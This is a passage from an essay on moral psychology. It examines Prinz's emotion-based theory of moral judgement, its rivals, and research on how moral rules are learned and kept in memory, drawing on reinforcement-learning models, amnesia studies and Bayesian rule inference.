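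Prinz also uses guilt and shame to distinguish moral disapproval from mere dislike. A man who finds insects physically revolting feels disgust when other people eat them or when he swallows one himself. If he thought it immoral to eat insects, he would also feel shame after eating one, and he might want to hide what he had done or make amends. Prinz therefore suggests that anger and disgust become moral when paired with dispositions to feel guilt and shame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticises Haidt for lacking a distinction of this kind, since we dislike many things that we don't consider wrong. Prinz's distinction has exceptions, however. A footballer may get angry with a team-mate who misses a penalty, and feel guilty when he misses one himself, without thinking it immoral to miss penalties.

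### Standing beliefs and occurrent judgements

Ruth, an employment lawyer, says in a lecture on pay that gender discrimination is wrong. She is thinking about her next slide and feels calm. That evening she learns that her own firm pays a woman less than the man at the next desk, and she is furious. A year later she realises that she passed over a better-qualified woman for promotion, and she feels guilty.

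On Prinz's theory, Ruth believed throughout that gender discrimination is wrong, even during the lecture, because she was disposed to have these emotions. This is her *standing* belief. When she condemns her firm that evening, she makes an *occurrent* judgement, a mental event at a particular time. Prinz holds that an occurrent moral judgement ordinarily contains an emotion, which expresses the underlying sentiment. Ruth's anger is therefore part of her verdict rather than a reaction to it, and plays the role in her thought that the word "wrong" plays in a sentence.

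Colin gives the same lecture from the same slides. But he wouldn't be angry to learn that his firm underpaid a woman, or that an employer had turned down his daughter because of her sex, and he wouldn't feel guilty if he discriminated against someone himself. In his 2006 paper, Prinz considers such a person confused or insincere. Colin could be sincere if he has never noticed that he lacks these feelings. He would then be mistaken about his own values, just as someone can wrongly believe he has got over his divorce.

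Prinz later ran a small survey to see whether other people attribute moral beliefs in this way. About twenty participants read about Frank, who tells his fraternity brothers that it is wrong to smoke marijuana but feels no anger or disgust when they do. One day he smokes it himself and feels no shame. Asked what Frank really thinks, 89.5 per cent said he finds smoking morally acceptable. Another group read about Fred, who says that smoking is fine but feels disgusted with his brothers when they smoke and ashamed when he does. In this group, 68.4 per cent said Fred really thinks smoking is wrong.

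Prinz acknowledges that people may distrust what others say about themselves, and that feelings could be good evidence of a moral belief without being the belief itself. Another difficulty is that Frank breaks his own rule, which is a reason to doubt his word whatever he feels. We would learn more about Colin from the survey if Frank had felt nothing but had also never used the drug.

### Why a calm judge does not refute the theory

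Prinz holds that a standing moral belief requires only a disposition to feel, so Ruth's calm during her lecture doesn't count against his theory. A critic would have to find someone who sincerely holds a moral belief but would feel nothing in any suitable circumstances. Scanning Ruth's brain during the lecture couldn't show that she is such a person.

This makes the theory hard to refute, perhaps too hard. A disposition shows itself only under the right conditions. A fragile glass, for example, may survive a fall if someone has wrapped it in foam. If Ruth were exhausted or sedated when she heard about the pay gap, we could infer little from her lack of anger. But if Prinz's defenders could always blame the conditions, no evidence could count against him. They would need to say in advance which conditions matter, for example that the person is alert, unmedicated and watching the discrimination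 happen to someone she likes. They would also need to say how much feeling is enough. A man who would feel brief irritation at one case of discrimination in fifty has some disposition to feel, but it is doubtful that his moral belief consists in it.

Prinz's claim about occurrent judgements is easier to test. In his 2015 paper he writes that, all else being equal, a standing value produces an emotional state when it becomes active in thought, and that there is no evidence that moral judgements ever occur without emotions. So he does need to explain Ruth's calm remark. He could say that she was only reporting a rule she had memorised, which seems plausible for a sentence on a slide. But suppose a student asks Ruth about an unusual bonus scheme, and she works through the details, finds that it discriminates against women and concludes, still calm, that it is wrong. She is then applying her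 belief to a new case, and it is harder to say that she is only reporting it.

In the same paper, Prinz allows that researchers might one day find people who make what look like moral judgements without emotion. He suggests that these would probably be a different kind of thought from ordinary moral judgements, and calls them "psychological exotica". Sentimentalists could then settle for a theory of the ordinary ones. In 2006 he defended a stronger position, that emotions are necessary for moral judgement. Without independent evidence that the emotionless judgements are a different kind of thought, he could dismiss any counterexample this way.

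Prinz also became more flexible about what "necessary" means, in reply to a commentary by the philosopher Yann Wilhelm. One could claim that the concept of a moral judgement requires motivation, just as the concept of a parent requires having a child. Or one could claim that the mental states we call moral judgements carry motivation by their nature. Wilhelm argued that Prinz should defend only the claim about mental states, which evidence can support. Prinz was inclined to agree, though he also sketched a defence of the conceptual claim. Without the conceptual claim, he can't rule Colin out by definition and has to argue from evidence that people like Colin don't exist, or that their thoughts about discrimination differ in kind from Ruth's.

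### Mistakes and reasoning

If judging an act wrong means feeling bad about it, it isn't obvious how a moral judgement could be mistaken. Prinz answers that our long-term memory links sentiments to types of action, such as stealing or breaking promises, and what we feel on a given day may not match those links. Suppose Ruth sips something foul while reading about a colleague who works from home on Fridays, and feels disgusted with him. If she has no standing sentiment against working from home, her judgement is mistaken by her own standards. She can also get the facts wrong. If she is furious with a firm for rejecting a woman because of her sex, but the woman had withdrawn her application, the firm didn't do what Ruth disapproves of.

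Prinz bases an argument for his theory on this possibility of error. A person outraged by an act can wonder whether it really is wrong, because she may not know where her outrage came from. But Prinz thinks she can't wonder whether she regards it as wrong. If she had only concluded that nobody could will the act as a universal law, she could wonder about both. Prinz infers that regarding something as wrong consists in a feeling such as outrage, not in a conclusion like Kant's.

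An example from Prinz's own 2007 book, which Alves (2013) describes in *Are Emotions Necessary and Sufficient for Making Moral Judgments?*, is a problem for this argument. A man grew up believing that homosexuality is wrong and has since rejected that belief, but he still has the old negative feelings. It seems that he could feel them strongly and still deny that he regards anything as wrong. Prinz responds that the man also disapproves of these feelings, which may weaken them over time, but that he remains partly homophobic until they have gone. Alves objects that on this account the man's old judgement is still correct, because it accurately reflects his sentiment, even though he sees no merit in it. Prinz has to say that appearances are misleading both here and in the case of the man at lunch, who seems to have a moral belief without the feelings.

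Prinz thinks reasoning is important to morality. We use it to work out what kind of act something is and to extend our basic values to new cases. A woman who objects to theft might reason that a friend who copies software without paying is stealing. But Prinz doubts that reasoning can supply the basic values themselves. He points out that philosophers have tried for centuries to derive them without agreeing on how. He also argues that social change alters them more than argument does. Attitudes to slavery, for example, changed with the industrial revolution. Scientific racism appeared only late in the history of slavery, which suggests to him that slavery wasn't simply based on false beliefs about race.

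These arguments work better against the view that everyone could reason their way to the same basic values than against the view that individuals reason their way to basic values, because people can be persuaded by reasoning that philosophers would reject. Prinz also accepts that there were compelling arguments against slavery. He thinks they gained acceptance when industrial life made the premise of human equality plausible, but people who accepted that premise could still have reasoned from it.

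### Why the theory leads to relativism

Prinz asks what the acts that people condemn, such as theft, insults, neglect, indecent exposure and incest, have in common. He argues that they don't all cause harm, because people condemn some acts that have no victim. They don't all violate autonomy either, and people approve of compulsory schooling, which does. He concludes that these acts are alike only in provoking disapproval. On this view, wrongness is the property of causing disapproval, much as being funny is the property of causing amusement.

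People disapprove of different things, so if an act is wrong because of how people respond to it, the truth of a moral judgement depends on whose responses it expresses. Prinz stresses that disagreement alone wouldn't establish relativism. Moral truth must also depend on our responses, and the disagreement must persist among people who know the facts and reason carefully. He expects it would persist, because temperament, age and social class all affect moral sentiments. Professional ethicists, who are experts at reasoning, disagree with one another and with their communities.

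Prinz's claim about acts without victims relies partly on Haidt's interviews about Julie and Mark. Prinz reports that only 20 per cent of the students revised their view on reflection, but 20 per cent was the share who accepted the incest before the interviewer challenged them. Royzman and colleagues found that people who condemn the couple generally doubt that the act is harmless, so the interviews also give Prinz less reason to think that condemned acts have nothing in common.

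Prinz also surveyed undergraduates about the meaning of moral words. He asked them to suppose that scientists had discovered two different kinds of things that people call immoral, and then asked whether we should replace the word with two new ones or keep it because we react in the same way to both. Three-quarters chose to keep "immoral". In parallel questions, three-quarters also chose to keep "red", but 55 per cent would replace "tuberculosis" and 65 per cent would replace "beetle". Prinz takes this as a sign that people are willing to treat wrongness as dependent on our responses. But a student who believes in objective moral facts might also keep the word, reasoning that cruelty and fraud are different kinds of act and both really are immoral.

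In his 2007 book, Prinz defined an act as wrong if some observer has a sentiment of disapprobation towards it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that almost every act has both critics and supporters, and so would be both wrong and right. He can avoid this by saying that acts are wrong only relative to a particular observer, and the relativism he defends in 2015 concerns judgements by different observers. Even then, if people came to approve of slavery, it would become right relative to them, although most of us would say that they had become worse people. Prinz could reply that our judgement that their slavery is wrong would still be true, but so would their judgement that it is right. It is also hard to see how Ruth could discover that one of her basic values is mistaken, since a closer look at her feelings would only tell her more accurately what she values.

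Someone could reject this relativism and still accept Prinz's account of moral belief. Fear is an emotion, but the dangers it detects can be objective. The eighteenth-century philosopher Francis Hutcheson may have thought that moral feelings likewise detect objective moral facts. Alves distinguishes Prinz's claim that we need emotions to have moral concepts from his claim that emotions determine which acts are wrong. The man at lunch is a problem only for the claim about concepts.

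### The rival view that emotions must be warranted

Many sentimentalists connect moral judgement with emotion differently. Allan Gibbard holds that to think stealing is wrong is to think that it makes sense for the thief to feel guilty and for others to resent him. John McDowell and David Wiggins similarly hold that to judge something good or bad is to judge that it merits a certain response. On this *warrant view*, which philosophers often call neo-sentimentalism, a moral judgement is about emotions but need not contain one. Colin could sincerely judge that discrimination warrants anger even if he is never disposed to feel any. The view also explains the former homophobe, who has a feeling that he judges to be unwarranted.

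Prinz objects that young children make moral judgements before they have the concepts that the warrant view requires. A four-year-old can think it is wrong to hit her brother, but she probably has no concept of an emotion being warranted. In 2015 Prinz extended the point to anyone with a limited ability to think about mental states. The warrant view seems to imply that such people can't make moral judgements, and he cites work by Shaun Nichols to show that they can.

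A defender could answer that a child can treat anger as warranted without having the concept of warrant. On Gibbard's original account, to think that an emotion makes sense is to accept norms that permit it, and accepting a norm is a basic state of mind that involves tendencies to act and feel. Suppose the girl gets angry with a boy who hits someone, insists that he should be sorry, and calms down when she learns that it was an accident. She may accept a norm about anger that she couldn't put into words. Alves, who favours the warrant view, similarly thinks that adults who can't give reasons for their moral judgements need only tacitly assume that there are reasons. But the less a defender requires of the child, the more she resembles the child Prinz describes, who simply has certain emotions in certain circumstances.

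Prinz's other objection is that the warrant view is circular. If guilt is the emotion of someone who thinks she has acted wrongly, then we can't explain what "wrong" means by saying that guilt is warranted. The word "warranted" raises the same difficulty. A reaction can be appropriate in one sense and inappropriate in another. For example, it may be inappropriate to laugh at an offensive joke even though the joke is funny. Defenders have to say which sense they mean, and if they mean that guilt is *morally* warranted, they are again using a moral idea to explain morality. Alves concedes that this is a serious problem for his side.

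McDowell and Wiggins accept the circle because they aren't trying to reduce moral ideas to non-moral ones. McDowell calls values and our responses to them "siblings", neither of which comes first. A circular explanation can still be informative. We can't fully explain buying without mentioning selling, but we learn something about both by learning how they are related. Prinz wants to avoid the circle, so he describes guilt without using the word "wrong". He suggests that it may be a blend of sadness and anxiety that people feel when they violate a social norm. Alves replies that Prinz avoids the circle only by leaving out what needed explaining. Prinz's theory may explain why people feel that morality makes demands on them, but not whether those demands are justified.

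Prinz also argues that his theory fits the psychological evidence better than the warrant view does. If moral judgements contain emotions, we should expect people to feel emotions when they judge, whereas the warrant view predicts only that they will think about emotions. This difference may be smaller than he suggests. Someone who decides that a lump on her neck warrants fear will usually become afraid, and someone who decides that an act warrants anger may well become angry. Both views would then predict that emotions often accompany moral judgements.

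### Where Haidt and Prinz part

Haidt could be right about what causes moral judgements even if Prinz were wrong about what they contain, and vice versa. Suppose people usually reasoned slowly and consciously about what a company had done, and became angry only at the end. Haidt's model would be false, but Prinz could still say that the anger was their moral judgement. Or suppose a flash of revulsion usually led people to an unemotional belief that an act was wrong, and they kept the belief after losing any disposition to feel revulsion or anything like it. Haidt could be right about what caused their judgements, but Prinz would be wrong that their belief was a disposition to feel.

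Haidt and Prinz also differ in how much emotion they require. A faint dislike is enough for one of Haidt's intuitions, whereas Prinz means anger, disgust, guilt and shame. If the man at lunch would feel nothing about hitting in any situation, Haidt can still count his judgements as moral, but Prinz has to deny that the man believes hitting is wrong or count his belief among the exotica.

Prinz would also explain the boy's childhood differently because, unlike Haidt, he finds the evidence for an evolved moral sense unconvincing. He sees no sign that chimpanzees feel disgust, guilt or shame, and he thinks that the moral differences between cultures and how much correction children receive suggest that morality is learned. If he is right, the shouting and the crying helped give the boy his moral emotions and taught him to direct them at hitting, rather than only awakening a response he was already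 prepared to have.

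## How a moral rule is learned and what memory keeps of it

The boy who stopped hitting his sister had seen her cry, his father had punished him, and somebody had probably told him explicitly that hitting is wrong. These experiences may have taught him different things. He may have learned to shrink from hitting, to feel guilty about it, or just that there is a rule against it. If he learned more than one of these, he could lose one without losing the others.

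### Punishment, coldness and other people's pain

The developmental psychologist Martin Hoffman studied what parents do when a child misbehaves. In 1967 he and Herbert Saltzstein identified three techniques: *power assertion*, *love withdrawal* and *other-oriented induction* (Yavuz, Dys and Malti, 2022). A parent who uses power assertion shouts, threatens or punishes, and the child is mainly afraid. A parent who uses love withdrawal turns cold or ignores the child, who becomes anxious about losing the parent's affection. A parent who uses induction points out what the child has done to someone else, for example by saying, "Look, she's crying because you hit her." Hoffman thought that induction leads the child to share some of the victim's distress, and that this distress becomes guilt once the child realises he caused it.

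Hoffman expected induction to work best, because a child who is merely afraid of his father has as much reason to avoid getting caught as to avoid hitting. *Parents' Use of Inductive Discipline* tested his ideas on 78 children aged about eleven to fourteen, using reports from the children, their mothers and their teachers. Children whose parents favoured induction over power assertion were more empathic, and the more empathic children were more helpful to others. These are correlations, and an empathic child may be easier to reason with, which would give his parents less reason to use power assertion.

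Hoffman also proposed that the message of an induction goes into semantic memory while the child forgets the setting, including who delivered the message, so that it later seems to be his own idea. That fits the man at lunch, who doesn't think of his father when he says that hitting is wrong. But Hoffman thought that empathy and guilt usually stay attached to the message, so he would not have expected the man to lose them along with the setting.

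The psychologist James Blair describes a simpler process that doesn't require a parent, summarised in *Action, Outcome, and Value* (Cushman 2013). Even without training, people find it unpleasant to witness crying or expressions of pain or fear, and these make an aggressor break off. After a child's hitting has made others cry a few times, the child begins to find hitting itself unpleasant, even before anyone cries. The child can acquire an aversion to insults and lies in the same way. Blair thinks this learning fails in psychopaths.

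On Blair's account, the sister's crying could have been enough to put the boy off hitting, even if their father had been out. But someone can be averse to causing distress without judging it wrong. A nurse who makes toddlers cry all day by vaccinating them may come to dread it, but she doesn't conclude that vaccination is wrong. A boy who makes his sister cry by winning at draughts may let her win next time without thinking he did anything wrong. Something has to separate these cases from hitting, and the obvious candidate is a rule.

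### A rule with a feeling behind it

Shaun Nichols builds his theory on this idea. He argued in *Norms with feeling* (2002), and at greater length in his book *Sentimental Rules* (2004), that people need two things to tell moral rules from conventional ones: a *normative theory*, which is a body of information about which actions are forbidden, and an affective mechanism that makes some of those actions upsetting. Vaccination is upsetting but not forbidden, and chewing gum in class is forbidden but not upsetting. Hitting is both, so people treat it as wrong even if a teacher allows it.

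If that is right, any rule backed by a strong feeling should look moral by Turiel's test, even a rule of table manners. Nichols therefore asked people about disgusting breaches of etiquette, such as a dinner guest who spits in his glass before drinking from it. They distinguished these from ordinary breaches in the same way that they distinguished moral offences. For example, they thought the spitting was more serious and were less willing to say that it would be fine if the host allowed it. In a follow-up, people who were not easily disgusted were more willing to say that the host's permission would make it fine, but they too generally said that the guest shouldn't spit. It seems that they still had the rule, but their weaker disgust made them treat it as more dependent on the host's permission.

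The main result has another possible explanation. A guest who spits in his glass makes the other guests feel sick, so people may condemn him for harming them, just as they condemn hitting. Disgust would then matter because it is unpleasant for the other guests, not because it affects the judgement of the person answering the question. The follow-up counts somewhat against this, since a person who is hard to disgust can still see that others are suffering. But such a person may underestimate how much they suffer.

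Rottman and Kelemen (2012), who study how children come to see acts as impure, describe norms and feelings in Nichols's model as two separable pathways. Children can learn that an act is forbidden without being disgusted by it, or be disgusted by it without learning that it is forbidden. The model implies that they acquire a robust moral rule only when both are present. It is less clear what happens to an adult who once had both and then loses the feeling. He would still know that hitting is forbidden, but he might come to see the rule as he sees the rule about gum, and say that hitting would be fine in an office that allowed it. Or his distress as a child may have led him to learn the rule as one that no authority can cancel, and he may still remember it that way after the distress has stopped. Nichols's follow-up can't distinguish between these possibilities, because people who are hard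 to disgust now were probably hard to disgust as children.

Feelings can also influence which rules are available to learn. In *On the genealogy of norms*, Nichols studied sixteenth-century etiquette rules and found that those against disgusting acts were much more likely to have survived than the rest. So even if a child feels nothing while learning a rule, other people's feelings may have helped that rule survive over the centuries.

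### Three things that learning may leave behind

By age forty-four, the man may have three different things stored from his childhood. He may have a *stated rule*, "hitting is wrong", in semantic memory, along with facts such as the boiling point of water. He can state it, reason from it and teach it to his children.

He may also have a *cached value*, a stored negative value for hitting that his brain built up from past outcomes and can use without recalling them. It would make him hesitate before hitting someone, even if he couldn't say why. This hesitation would be an automatic evaluation, so it would count as affect even if he noticed no feeling.

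Finally, he may have a sentiment in Prinz's sense, a standing disposition to have emotions about hitting. A cached negative value for hitting makes him less likely to hit, but a sentiment would also make him angry with a stranger who hits a child and guilty if he did it himself. Cushman likewise warns that emotion, affect and stored value are not identical, and suggests that much of what psychologists have called emotional in moral judgement is really negative value.

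All three could come from the same few afternoons, or they could arise separately. A child who never hit anyone, and whose parents calmly told him not to, might at first have only the stated rule.

### How a value can outlast the events that created it

Cushman bases his account of moral judgement on two ways of choosing what to do. Computer scientists distinguished them first, and neuroscientists later found signs of both in the brain. *Model-based* choice resembles ordinary reasoning, in that a person imagines what each option would lead to and picks the one with the best results. In *model-free* choice, the person takes whichever available action has the highest cached, or stored, value, without considering where it will lead.

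In some experiments, a hungry rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then take it out, feed it until it no longer wants food, and put it back. Under some conditions the rat keeps pressing, because pressing has acquired a value of its own that doesn't depend on expecting food. Under other conditions it stops, which suggests that rats can also choose an action by the outcome they expect from it.

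A simple rule describes how a cached value changes. Let V be the value stored for an action, r the outcome that has just followed it, and α (alpha) a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a single experience counts. Then:

V ← V + α(r − V)

The arrow means that the amount on the right replaces the old value. The difference r − V is the *prediction error*, the gap between the actual reward and the predicted one. In Cushman's example, an action with a value of 1.3 brings a reward of 2.0, and the value moves part of the way, to 1.5.

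Suppose, with invented numbers, that hitting starts with a value of 0 for the boy, the crying and shouting count as an outcome of −1, and α is 0.5. The value falls to −0.5 the first time he hits his sister, to −0.75 the second time and to −0.875 the third. The steps get smaller because the outcome surprises him less each time. If he then hits someone and nothing bad happens, r is 0 and the value rises to −0.875 + 0.5 × 0.875 = −0.4375. This one harmless experience has halved his aversion, but he can recall and believe the sentence "hitting is wrong" as before.

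The boy does not need to remember any of these occasions. Cushman points out that a learner who updates a value this way can track how an action usually turns out without storing each outcome. The same value of −0.875 could have come from three bad experiences or from thirty milder ones. So the man's inability to recall his childhood scoldings is not evidence that they have stopped affecting him.

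The equation also has no term for the passage of time. V changes only when there is a new outcome, and a boy who stops hitting never finds out whether the outcome would be different now. In this model, his aversion could therefore stay at −0.875 for forty years. Real brains may lose stored values through disuse. But the model shows that the man could be calm and still have the aversion, which he might feel only if he raised his hand to hit someone.

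Cushman and colleagues asked people to perform violent acts that they knew were harmless, such as hitting a plastic doll against a table or firing a fake gun at the experimenter. The participants' blood vessels constricted, a sign of aversion. The effect was stronger than when they watched someone else do the same thing or made similar movements with no violent meaning. This suggests that the actions themselves had a negative value for these people. If imagining an injury had caused the reaction, watching should have caused it too.

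Such aversions also seem to influence how people judge others. In studies that Cushman ran with Miller and Hannikainen, participants rated how upset they would be to do various things, including stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife. Those who expected to be more upset were also more likely to condemn people who harm one person to save several in moral dilemmas, even when the tasks were two years apart. How upset they expected to be at seeing harm, such as a footballer breaking his leg, predicted their judgements weakly at best. However, participants reported how they expected to feel, so the ratings could reflect a sentiment against violence as easily as a cached value.

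In *Models of morality*, Crockett (2013) adds a *Pavlovian* system, which makes people hold back by reflex when they expect something bad. On this account, each of the three systems counts for or against an action, and the choice depends on the total. Someone might calculate that pushing one man off a bridge would save five others from a runaway trolley and still refuse to push him, because pushing people has led to bad results before and the thought of the man's screams makes her freeze. Experience can teach people what to expect, but Crockett treats the tendency to hold back as fixed. So even a man with no cached value for hitting might hold back from it if he expected blood.

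Cached values can form without personal experience. Most of the participants who recoiled from firing the fake gun had presumably never shot anyone. Crockett suggests that children attach negative values to violence partly because adults tell them it is forbidden and warn them of the consequences. The model-based system can then simulate the action and its results, and use these simulations to train the model-free system. The stated rule could therefore help create a cached value or restore one that had faded.

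Ayars (2016) doubts that cached values explain moral judgement. People learn to avoid many things that they don't consider immoral, such as touching a hot stove, so judging an act wrong must require something more than a learned aversion. Ayars also notes that there is little evidence for a central prediction of the theory, that people with different histories of reward and punishment will make different moral judgements, other things being equal. Cushman himself accepts that learning from reward explains only some moral aversions. The aversion to sibling incest, for example, seems to have an innate basis. The evidence from fake guns therefore supports the claim that people have cached values for violent acts better than the claim that the man is expressing such a value when he says that hitting is wrong.

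### If the capacity to feel disappeared

If an illness took away the man's capacity for emotion at forty-four but left his general knowledge intact, he should still be able to state his rule and reason from it.

Someone who lost the ability to feel anger and guilt would immediately lose his moral sentiment, because a sentiment is a disposition to feel those emotions. On Prinz's theory, he would also lose his ordinary moral belief.

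The effect on the cached value would depend on the damage. If the illness only stopped new outcomes from registering as bad, r would be 0 however much a victim cried, but the old value would remain at first. The man would go on avoiding violence out of habit, much as the well-fed rat goes on pressing the lever. If he did start hitting people, his aversion would shrink each time. With the numbers used above, five such experiences would take it from −0.875 to about −0.03. An illness that destroyed the stored values, or his ability to use them, would remove his aversion immediately.

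A child who never had the capacity could still learn the rule by being told it, but he would have no sentiment. Other people's distress would not give hitting a negative value for him, although punishment might if he minded being punished. The closest real examples of these imaginary cases are patients with VMPFC damage, who have lost normal emotional responses, and people with psychopathy, who never fully developed them.

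We therefore can't tell from what the man says at lunch which of the three he still has. To test for the cached value, we could ask him to hit a false leg with a rubber hammer and see whether he hesitates.

### How events turn into general knowledge

Memory researchers generally hold that the hippocampus, a structure deep in each temporal lobe, quickly ties together the details of a single event. The cortex changes more slowly and tends to keep what many events have in common. Suppose the boy hit his sister once in the kitchen, once in the garden and once in the back of the car. His father's words were also different each time, so no later event reinforced the place or the words. But the sequence was always the same: he hit her, she cried and he got into trouble. Each repetition strengthened his memory of that sequence, and so did thinking or talking about it later. Eventually he could know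 how such episodes go without being able to recall any one of them.

Researchers disagree about what happens to the original memory. On the older view, the cortex gradually takes over the whole memory, which then no longer depends on the hippocampus. On a more recent view, the cortex develops a separate, schematic version that can exist alongside the detailed one, and the detailed one depends on the hippocampus for as long as it lasts.

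A patient known as K.C. helps decide between the two views. He lost almost all his hippocampus on both sides in a motorcycle accident in 1981. According to *Memory as Social Glue*, he could no longer relive any event from his life, however old, but kept most of the facts he had learned before the accident. If old memories became independent of the hippocampus with all their details intact, he should have been able to relive his childhood. The newer view fits his case better, though his injury also damaged other parts of his brain.

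On either view, the feeling could remain as the details fade. The schematic version might include the information that hitting leads to misery, and a cached value could persist in other circuits. Learning a rule also doesn't erase the episodes in a healthy brain. *Morality across time* reports from a series of studies that people asked for memories of their own lives often recall events with a moral side, and that such events appear more reliably in these memories than in the futures people imagine. The man at lunch may still be able to recall his sister's crying if asked, though he doesn't need to in order to answer his colleague.

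Some of his moral knowledge may never have been episodic in any important sense. Many parents say "we don't hit" hundreds of times, and a child can learn that sentence the way he learns the names of colours, without any particular occasion worth remembering.

### Moral judgement without remembered events

People with severe amnesia still seem able to make moral judgements, which suggests that these judgements don't require reliving the events that taught people their principles. K.C. was polite, friendly and cooperative. Another patient, H.M., lost the ability to form new memories of events after surgeons removed parts of both his temporal lobes in 1953. Suzanne Corkin, who studied him for decades, wrote that he had "high moral standards with respect to right and wrong" in his own conduct. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*,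 a review that quotes her, also describes a study in which patients with hippocampal damage changed their opinion of a person's character even more than healthy people did after learning that the person had done something morally wrong.

These patients also have moral emotions. An abstract from Washington University in St. Louis describes evidence that people with episodic amnesia feel and understand pride, shame and regret. Shame and regret seem to require thinking about something one has done, but a person can know that he once let down a friend, and be ashamed of it, without being able to relive the occasion. For Prinz's theory, this means that a person can lose the memory of an episode and still keep the sentiment.

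In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) compared five men who had damage to both hippocampi with eleven healthy men of similar age and intelligence. The patients recalled fewer details of events from their lives, but their semantic memory was normal. Everyone read 50 short stories and said what they would do in each. Thirteen of the stories set one person's life or safety against that of others. In one, a submarine is running out of oxygen, and the captain can save the crew only by shooting an injured man who will die anyway.

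The patients approved of the harmful act in 33.8 per cent of these hard cases, and the healthy men in 65.0 per cent. In the easy cases, such as leaving a bleeding hiker at the roadside to protect one's leather seats, the patients never approved and the healthy men approved 2.7 per cent of the time. So the patients could tell that some acts were clearly wrong, and they were stricter than the healthy men in the hard cases.

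Electrodes on the participants' fingers measured skin conductance, which rises with emotional arousal. The patients had higher readings than the healthy men, and most of them explained their answers in the hard cases by a gut feeling against harming anyone. Most healthy men said they had felt the same aversion but had then weighed it against the lives saved, often picturing the scene in detail. McCormick and colleagues suggest that the patients' aversion dominated because they couldn't visualise the consequences. In Cushman's terms, they may have relied on the value of the action because they had trouble imagining the outcome. The skin readings are limited evidence for this, because the patients also had higher readings for stories with no moral content, including one about harvesting turnips, and may have been more aroused by the whole task.

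Other studies give inconsistent results. Healthy people tend to reject harmful acts more often when they vividly imagine themselves in the scene. Craver and Keven (2016), in *Moral judgment in episodic amnesia*, found that people with episodic amnesia still made moral judgements and that vivid imagining still influenced them, which suggests that its effect doesn't depend on episodic memory. Verfaellie, Hunsberger and Keane (2021), in *Episodic processes in moral decisions*, described earlier results from amnesic patients as inconsistent. They expected their own patients to differ from healthy people only when asked what they themselves would do. Instead, the wording made no difference to either group, and the patients were less willing than healthy people to accept harm for the sake of a good outcome and rated the acts as more emotionally intense.

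One of Verfaellie's patients did not follow the pattern of rejecting harm. This patient's brain damage extended into both amygdalas, which are important for fear and other emotions. But van Honk, Terburg and colleagues, in *Breakdown of utilitarian moral judgement after basolateral amygdala damage*, found that people with damage to one part of the amygdala rarely chose to sacrifice anyone, so a working amygdala may not be why the other patients rejected harm.

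The groups are small, and the studies disagree mostly about how the patients handle hard dilemmas. They agree on the point that matters for the man at lunch, which is that people can judge acts right or wrong when they have largely lost the ability to relive their past. This shows that a principle can survive without memories of the episodes that taught it. But the studies can't show that it survives without the feelings, because all these patients could still feel, and some apparently felt more than healthy people do.

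### Learning a rule from examples

Nichols has since described a way of learning moral rules that doesn't require emotion. In *Rational Rules* (2021), he argues that people infer what a rule covers from the examples they meet, much as a statistician would. A child who is told not to hurt people still has to work out, for example, whether the rule covers only what he does to others or also standing by while someone gets hurt.

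Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the boy is considering two rules. The narrow one forbids hitting, kicking, biting and pushing. The broad one forbids twelve things: those four and eight ways of letting someone get hurt, such as saying nothing when his sister reaches for a hot pan. He then comes across three examples of forbidden behaviour, one each of hitting, biting and pushing. Both rules forbid all three, but the examples aren't equally likely under the two rules.

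If the examples are drawn at random from whatever the rule forbids, each had a 1 in 4 chance of being chosen under the narrow rule and a 1 in 12 chance under the broad one. The chance of getting these three in a row is (1/4)³, or 1 in 64, under the narrow rule and (1/12)³, or 1 in 1,728, under the broad one, so the evidence favours the narrow rule by 27 to 1. If the rule also covered letting people get hurt, it would be odd that none of the three examples involved that.

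The boy's confidence should also depend on what he thought beforehand. If he had no preference between the two rules, he should now be about 96 per cent sure of the narrow one. If he had thought the broad rule nine times as likely, the odds would now be only 3 to 1 in favour of the narrow one. If his father scolds him for keeping quiet about the hot pan, he should drop the narrow rule altogether, however many cases of hitting he has seen.

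Nichols and his colleagues tested adults with made-up rules. People who saw only examples of someone doing a forbidden thing tended to infer that the rule prohibited doing it but not allowing it to happen. People whose examples also included someone allowing it inferred that the rule prohibited both. This could explain why many people think it is worse to harm someone than to let harm happen. If most of the examples they met as children were of people doing harm, they could have learned this distinction without having a special emotion about doing harm.

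The calculation assumes that the rule determines which examples the child meets, but the child's own behaviour also helps determine them. A small boy who hits his sister every day but rarely watches her reach for a hot pan would be scolded mostly for hitting under either rule. If his behaviour alone determined the examples, they would fit both rules equally well, and the advantage of 27 to 1 would disappear. A child who also hears adults criticise other people, or who listens to stories, gets a better sample.

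In this process the father's shouting matters only as information. The boy could have learned just as much about what the rule forbids from a calm "no", as long as he was paying attention. So a child could in principle learn the whole content of "don't hit" without any distress, which would make developmental dependence false for the stated rule. Developmental dependence could still be true of most actual children, because fear and sympathy hold their attention well.

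But inference doesn't explain why the rule should matter to the child. He could infer how a bishop moves in chess in the same way, and not care when somebody moves it wrongly. The examples alone also don't show him that a teacher can suspend the rule about gum but not the rule about hitting. Nichols partly answers this second problem by arguing that people treat wide agreement as evidence that a claim holds for everyone. A child who finds that every adult he meets condemns hitting, while schools differ about gum, could infer that the two rules have different standing, but he might still not care about either.

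*Sentimental Rules* appeals here to a feeling attached to the forbidden act. But Cushman suggests that the brain can store values for mental actions as well as physical ones, so recalling a rule and applying it may acquire a positive value if doing so has been rewarded before. A child praised for keeping to the rules of games, queues and classrooms might become attached to following rules in general, including rules whose purpose he has never felt. As an adult, he could then lose his aversion to hitting and still refrain from it, because he had kept the habit of looking for the rule that applied and following it.

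## Whether changing what people feel changes what they judge

A child may be able to learn what a rule forbids without feeling distress, but adults might still need feelings to judge by it. One way to test this is to change what people feel while keeping the act the same, and see whether their judgement changes. Suppose people are randomly assigned to a clean room or one that smells of sewage, and all read about a student who steals library books. If those in the smelly room condemn the student more severely, the smell is the most likely reason.

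Psychologists call disgust at the smell an *incidental emotion*, because its cause has nothing to do with the act people are judging. Disgust at the theft itself would be an *integral emotion*. Integral emotions are harder to study, because they come with thoughts about the act. May (2018) points out in *The Limits of Emotion in Moral Judgment* that someone who is angry about a stolen wallet also believes the thief had no justification, so we can't easily tell whether the anger or the belief made the person condemn the theft. Most experimenters have therefore used disgust, which people often feel when nobody has done anything wrong, such as when they find maggots in a bin.

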